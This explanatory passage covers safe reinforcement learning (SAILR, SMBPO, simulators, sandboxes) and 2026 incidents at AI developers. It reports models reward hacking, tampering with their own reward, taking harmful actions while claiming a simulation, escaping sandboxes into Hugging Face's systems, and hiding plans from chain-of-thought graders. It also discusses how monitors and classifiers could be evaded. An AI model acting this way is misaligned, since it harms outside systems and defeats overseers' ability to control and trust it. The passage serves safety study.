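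In simulated robotics tasks, Wagener and colleagues trained SAILR with PPO and compared it with several standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms. SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training episodes as they did. Its final policies performed competitively and were safe without the intervention mechanism.

This is consistent with the Snake results. An agent that learned the penalties in Snake perfectly would also avoid every blocked corridor, except where every corridor was too risky. The Snake agents fell short because their networks didn't learn the penalties well enough, and the $\varepsilon$ in SAILR's guarantee covers this kind of shortfall. The tasks also differ, because an opponent in Snake can force the agent into positions it would never choose to enter, so a small error in the agent's values can have more serious consequences.

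SAILR also requires the agent to have an acceptable action of its own wherever the mechanism might intervene. This is always true if the backup policy uses the same actions as the agent, but may not be if the backup is an external kill switch. Suppose a robot is rolling towards the canal and only its owner can operate the emergency brake. Every move the robot can make now leads to an intervention, so it has no safe move to learn, although the penalty can still teach it not to start down the slope.

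## Can an agent learn from a penalty without causing the harm?

Penalising an agent for proposing a blocked action lets it learn from the mistake without carrying it out, but someone has to know beforehand which actions to block. The agent could instead learn from harm it predicts, from records of earlier accidents, or from mistakes it makes in a simulator or on a computer cut off from the outside world.

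### Penalties in imagined rollouts

A designer can often describe an accident without knowing which actions lead to it. Thomas and colleagues give as examples a robot hitting an object at speed, a car on the wrong side of the road and a sudden rise in a patient's blood glucose. A model-free agent can't use such a description until an accident happens. But an agent that has learned to predict the results of its actions can compare each predicted state with the description and receive a penalty for an accident it has only predicted.

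Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), alternates between real steps and imagined rollouts, which are short sequences of predicted steps:

1. The agent acts at random in the real environment to collect its first data.
2. It completes a real episode with its current policy and adds the steps to the data.
3. Several neural networks learn from all the data so far to predict the next state and the reward. They start from different random parameters, so their predictions differ.
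4. The algorithm recalculates the penalty $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards so far, using the bound that guarantees a large enough penalty.
5. Starting from real states in the data, the agent imagines the next 10 steps under its current policy. A randomly chosen network predicts each step.
6. The agent updates its Q-values and its policy on batches that are one-tenth real and nine-tenths imagined, and goes back to step 2.

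The penalty enters in the last step, through the target for the Q-value:

$$y = r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{C}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } s' \text{ is unsafe} \\[2ex] \text{the estimated value of continuing from } s' & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula treats real and imagined accidents alike.

Suppose the delivery robot has a map that marks the canal as unsafe, and has so far driven only on dry land. It has learned that going east moves it one cell to the east. When it is on the bank, its networks therefore predict that going east would put it in a canal cell, so it can learn to avoid the move without ever making it. Unlike a model-free robot, it can respond to the size of the penalty before its first fall.

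Thomas and colleagues prove a guarantee for a more cautious version of this idea. Here the model predicts a set of possible next states, $\hat T(s,a)$, and the agent values each action by the worst state in the set:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward including the penalty. If the set always contains the true next state, this pessimistic value is never higher than the true value. With a large enough penalty, the true value of every unsafe action is below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, which is the least an agent can earn by staying safe forever. So if the highest pessimistic value in a state reaches that amount, the action that has it must be safe.

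When the agent is in a state far from any it has seen, the set must be large to contain the true next state. Then probably no action will reach the required value, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

The algorithm they tested averages over the networks instead of assuming the worst, because this worked better in practice. They think assuming the worst was too cautious and held back exploration. In the canal example, suppose one of five networks predicts that the cell to the east is water and the other four predict dry ground. With a penalty of 5, going east is worth 4 if the cell is water and 9 if it is dry. The worst case is 4, so a robot that assumes the worst takes the bridge, which is worth 7.29. The average is 8, so a robot that averages drives into the canal, even though the penalty is almost three times the 1.71 that would deter it with a correct model.

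The experiments used four simulated robots rewarded for moving forward. The one-legged hopper, the four-legged ant and the humanoid had to avoid falling over, and the cheetah had to keep its head off the ground. Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with four model-free methods. One adjusts a penalty weight, and another penalises the agent according to a learned estimate of risk. SQRL combines an adjustable penalty with a filter that rejects actions whose estimated risk is too high, and Recovery RL switches to a backup policy when the estimated risk is high.

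Over five runs per method, SMBPO earned similar or higher returns with far fewer violations. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give totals. The agent that learned from penalties had fewer accidents during training than two agents that used a form of blocking. But those blocks relied on learned risk estimates, so the result is only weak evidence about how penalties compare with a shield whose map is correct from the start.

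The same algorithm with $C$ set to 0 learned about as fast but had more violations. To be safe, an agent that can predict accidents also needs a reason to avoid them.

### Why the model still needs some real accidents

SMBPO reduces accidents but does not eliminate them. The random actions in its first step are an obvious source, because a humanoid robot that moves its joints at random will probably soon fall over.

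Later accidents can come from errors in the model. Each predicted step starts from the previous prediction, so errors build up. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, a 10-step rollout is entirely right about 60 per cent of the time, and a 50-step rollout only 8 per cent. Thomas and colleagues keep the rollouts short for this reason, but a short rollout misses any accident that takes longer to happen. If a car needs 15 steps to brake, a 10-step rollout can contain no collision even when it is already too late to stop.

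The agent also needs data about the kind of movement that ends in an accident. The robot with the map can predict a fall because going east works the same way on the bank as everywhere else. If the bank is muddy and the wheels slide there, the robot can't learn this by driving on firm ground. It has to slide at least once, though a slide that stops short of the water may be enough. In Prakash and colleagues' gridworlds, a learned model prevented many catastrophes but by no means all.

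### Simulators and recorded data

People can also write the model themselves. In a simulator, the robot can fall into the canal ten thousand times, using only computing time. The designer then has to assume that what the robot learned also holds at the real canal. Where it doesn't, the robot makes a transfer error.

A simple bound shows how quickly small errors can add up. Suppose that at every step there is a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ that the simulator and the real world produce different results. Over $n$ steps, the real probability of an accident can then exceed the simulated one by up to

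$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a policy that never has an accident in the simulator could still have one in almost 10 per cent of real runs of 100 steps, and in 63 per cent of runs of 1,000 steps. More training in the same simulator doesn't help if the policy is already as safe as it can be there. Designers can instead vary the simulator, for instance by making the bank more slippery in some runs than in others. This helps if the real bank's slipperiness falls within the range they try.

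Simulations can also fail with language models because a model may behave differently if it takes its surroundings for a simulation. During a security test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic, took harmful actions on the real internet. Anthropic later built simulated exercises based on this and other incidents. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

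The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30 per cent figure may therefore overstate what they would do on real systems, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result outside the simulation. Directly measuring the difference between their simulated and real behaviour would mean letting the models attack real systems.

Recorded data let an agent learn from accidents that have already happened. Thomas and colleagues say that expert information, such as recorded data or interventions at dangerous moments, can greatly improve safety during training. With a fixed record, the agent is also less likely to forget what it has learned, because the accidents stay in the training data no matter how safe it becomes.

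Recorded data may not include the harm the agent needs to learn to avoid. If careful drivers made 10,000 trips along the canal and nobody drove into it, the record contains no penalties. The network's estimate of the value of going east is then a guess. If the guess is too high, an agent that learns while driving would correct it by falling in, but an agent that learns only from the record keeps the error until somebody deploys it. A cautious algorithm can avoid this by preferring actions that appear often in the record, but the robot then drives much as the careful drivers did and may miss a better route that none of them took.

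Even a large record without accidents can't rule out a small risk. If an action is tried $n$ times without an accident, its true risk could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 safe attempts, a risk of about 1 per cent is therefore still possible. Showing that the risk is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without an accident.

Serious accidents can also be very rare in existing records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for cases like the one involving Mythos 5. It found four incidents, which took place in seven test runs, and no others as severe. If a model were trained on random batches of 1,000 of these transcripts, only about one batch in 69,000 would include any of the seven runs. Accidents can also be difficult to find, as an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents.

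### What a language model knows before it acts

Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of accidents and warnings about them. The model may therefore predict that deleting a company's database would do harm, although it has never deleted one. Instructing the model in plain words not to take an action can also make that action less likely before the first attempt. The argument that an agent must cause harm before a penalty can teach it anything assumes that the agent starts with no information about the danger, which is not true of a language model.

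For a softmax policy, this kind of knowledge changes the starting scores. At the canal, a robot with equal scores goes east on one visit in four. If east starts 7 points below each of the other moves, the robot goes east on about one visit in 3,300. Over a million visits without further learning, it would fall about 300 times instead of 250,000. Prior knowledge can prevent most accidents and make the first one much less likely, but the first one can still happen.

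A model may also have the relevant knowledge and still do harm. In another of the incidents Anthropic analysed, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

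Mythos 5 was less responsive to such evidence. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results from the incident without the context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the task. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as reasoning biased towards continuing the task. A penalty could therefore still be useful for a model that already knows what is harmful, by changing how the model acts on that knowledge.

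Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to take harmful actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the training task instead of completing it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with such flaws. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Another language model simulated the results of every action in the tests, so the actions did no real damage.

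So other rewards may reinforce the harmful actions that a penalty is meant to discourage. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model after finding signs of reward hacking. Part of the reward was meant to encourage honesty, and the model had learned to increase it by adding disclaimers. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the system. During that time, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

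### Penalising a tool call or refusing it

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are programs it can call to run code, change files or send messages. Developers can discourage unsafe calls by letting them run and having a grader subtract reward afterwards. They can also block unsafe calls with a permission rule, which checks each call before it runs. These methods work like the penalty and the block at the canal, except that a text description of what is forbidden can replace the map.

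OpenAI recommends both penalising unsafe actions and blocking them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's 2026 guidelines call for graders that penalise models for exploiting their training environments. The guidelines also call for stronger sandboxes and for live monitoring that can pause a run before it leads to harm.

The penalty works only if the grader detects unsafe calls often enough. Suppose a model can solve a task only by making an unsafe call. Solving the task earns a reward of 1, and a detected unsafe call incurs a penalty of 5. If the grader detects nine in ten of these calls, each one earns $1 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.5$ on average, and the model learns to avoid them. If the grader detects only one in ten, each one earns $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ on average, which is more than the model gets for giving up, so training makes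 unsafe calls more common.

A permission rule that blocks only one unsafe call in ten isn't much use either, since it lets the other nine through. But detecting unsafe calls is easier for a grader, because it can use the whole run and its consequences, while the rule has to be applied before the call is executed.

Permission rules also usually judge one action at a time, so a rule that refuses any payment above 100 euros would allow 50 payments of 99 euros. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods took sequences of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, then restored limited access after adding safeguards, including a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed earlier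 cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor.

An agent can also learn to get past a rule, as it did with the Blocker in Road Runner. In its evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier that stops a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, modified so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it.

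Developers could leave every interrupted run out of the training data, so that getting caught brings neither reward nor penalty. This would probably weaken the model's incentive to evade the classifier without removing it, because a run in which the model does so and solves the task would still earn its full reward.

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A grader could take away reward when this reasoning contains a plan to do harm, so the model would get the penalty without causing the harm. But the model could also avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning and carrying it out anyway. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning, but found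 in 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

Anthropic has some evidence about how well blocking would have worked in its own incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in some of its products would have stopped two of the three incidents it tested. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim that the environment was simulated misled the monitor. Anthropic also found that adding training environments designed to improve the model's behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. These results measure different things on different tests, so they can't show whether a penalty or a refusal would have prevented more harm.

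### A sandbox around an agent that makes mistakes

A training sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a model can run code and make mistakes without affecting anything outside, as long as the isolation works. The isolation is a hard constraint, but the model is otherwise free to act. For example, it can delete every file in the sandbox, receive a penalty and start again with a fresh copy.

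The expected number of times a model gets out is

$$N \times p \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of training runs, $p$ is the probability that the model tries to get out in a given run, and $q$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds. With a million runs, one attempt in 1,000 runs and one success in 10,000 attempts, the expected number is 0.1. But if getting out helps the model earn reward, training can increase $p$. If the model tries in one run in ten, the expected number rises to 10, although the sandbox is as strong as before. A penalty for attempts inside the sandbox can therefore make the sandbox safer, provided that the grader notices them.

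This calculation treats $q$ as constant, but a model that has found a gap once may find it again, and a more capable model may find gaps that earlier models missed.

In July 2026, in one of several containment failures that year, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Evaluations test a model, usually without changing it, so the agents did not cause this harm in the course of learning. But training runs rely on the same kind of isolation, and OpenAI reviewed its isolation for both.

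In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

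Anthropic's four incidents also happened in evaluations. An outside partner's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. The company paused its external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or a better classifier.

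In September, a sandbox failed and a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a human began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An agent that makes a tool call every 10 seconds could make about 100 calls in those 18 minutes. Such monitoring can limit the damage, but unlike a working block, it doesn't prevent the first harmful action. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

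Fast detection could still have made a large difference in July. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring, an alert went out about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. In the original incident, they broke into Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order.

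OpenAI now argues against relying on a sandbox alone. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's training to prevent harm, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring while the model is learning. It also says that training frontier models without live internet access is responsible. Models trained this way miss some useful experience because they can't practise on the real internet, which again raises the problem of transferring what they learn from an imitation to the real thing.

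OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new capabilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI models.

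Some of the evidence has to come from attempts to break the sandbox. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape before an evaluation begins, under close human supervision and without internet access. It recommends running this test inside a second sandbox, in case the model escapes the first.
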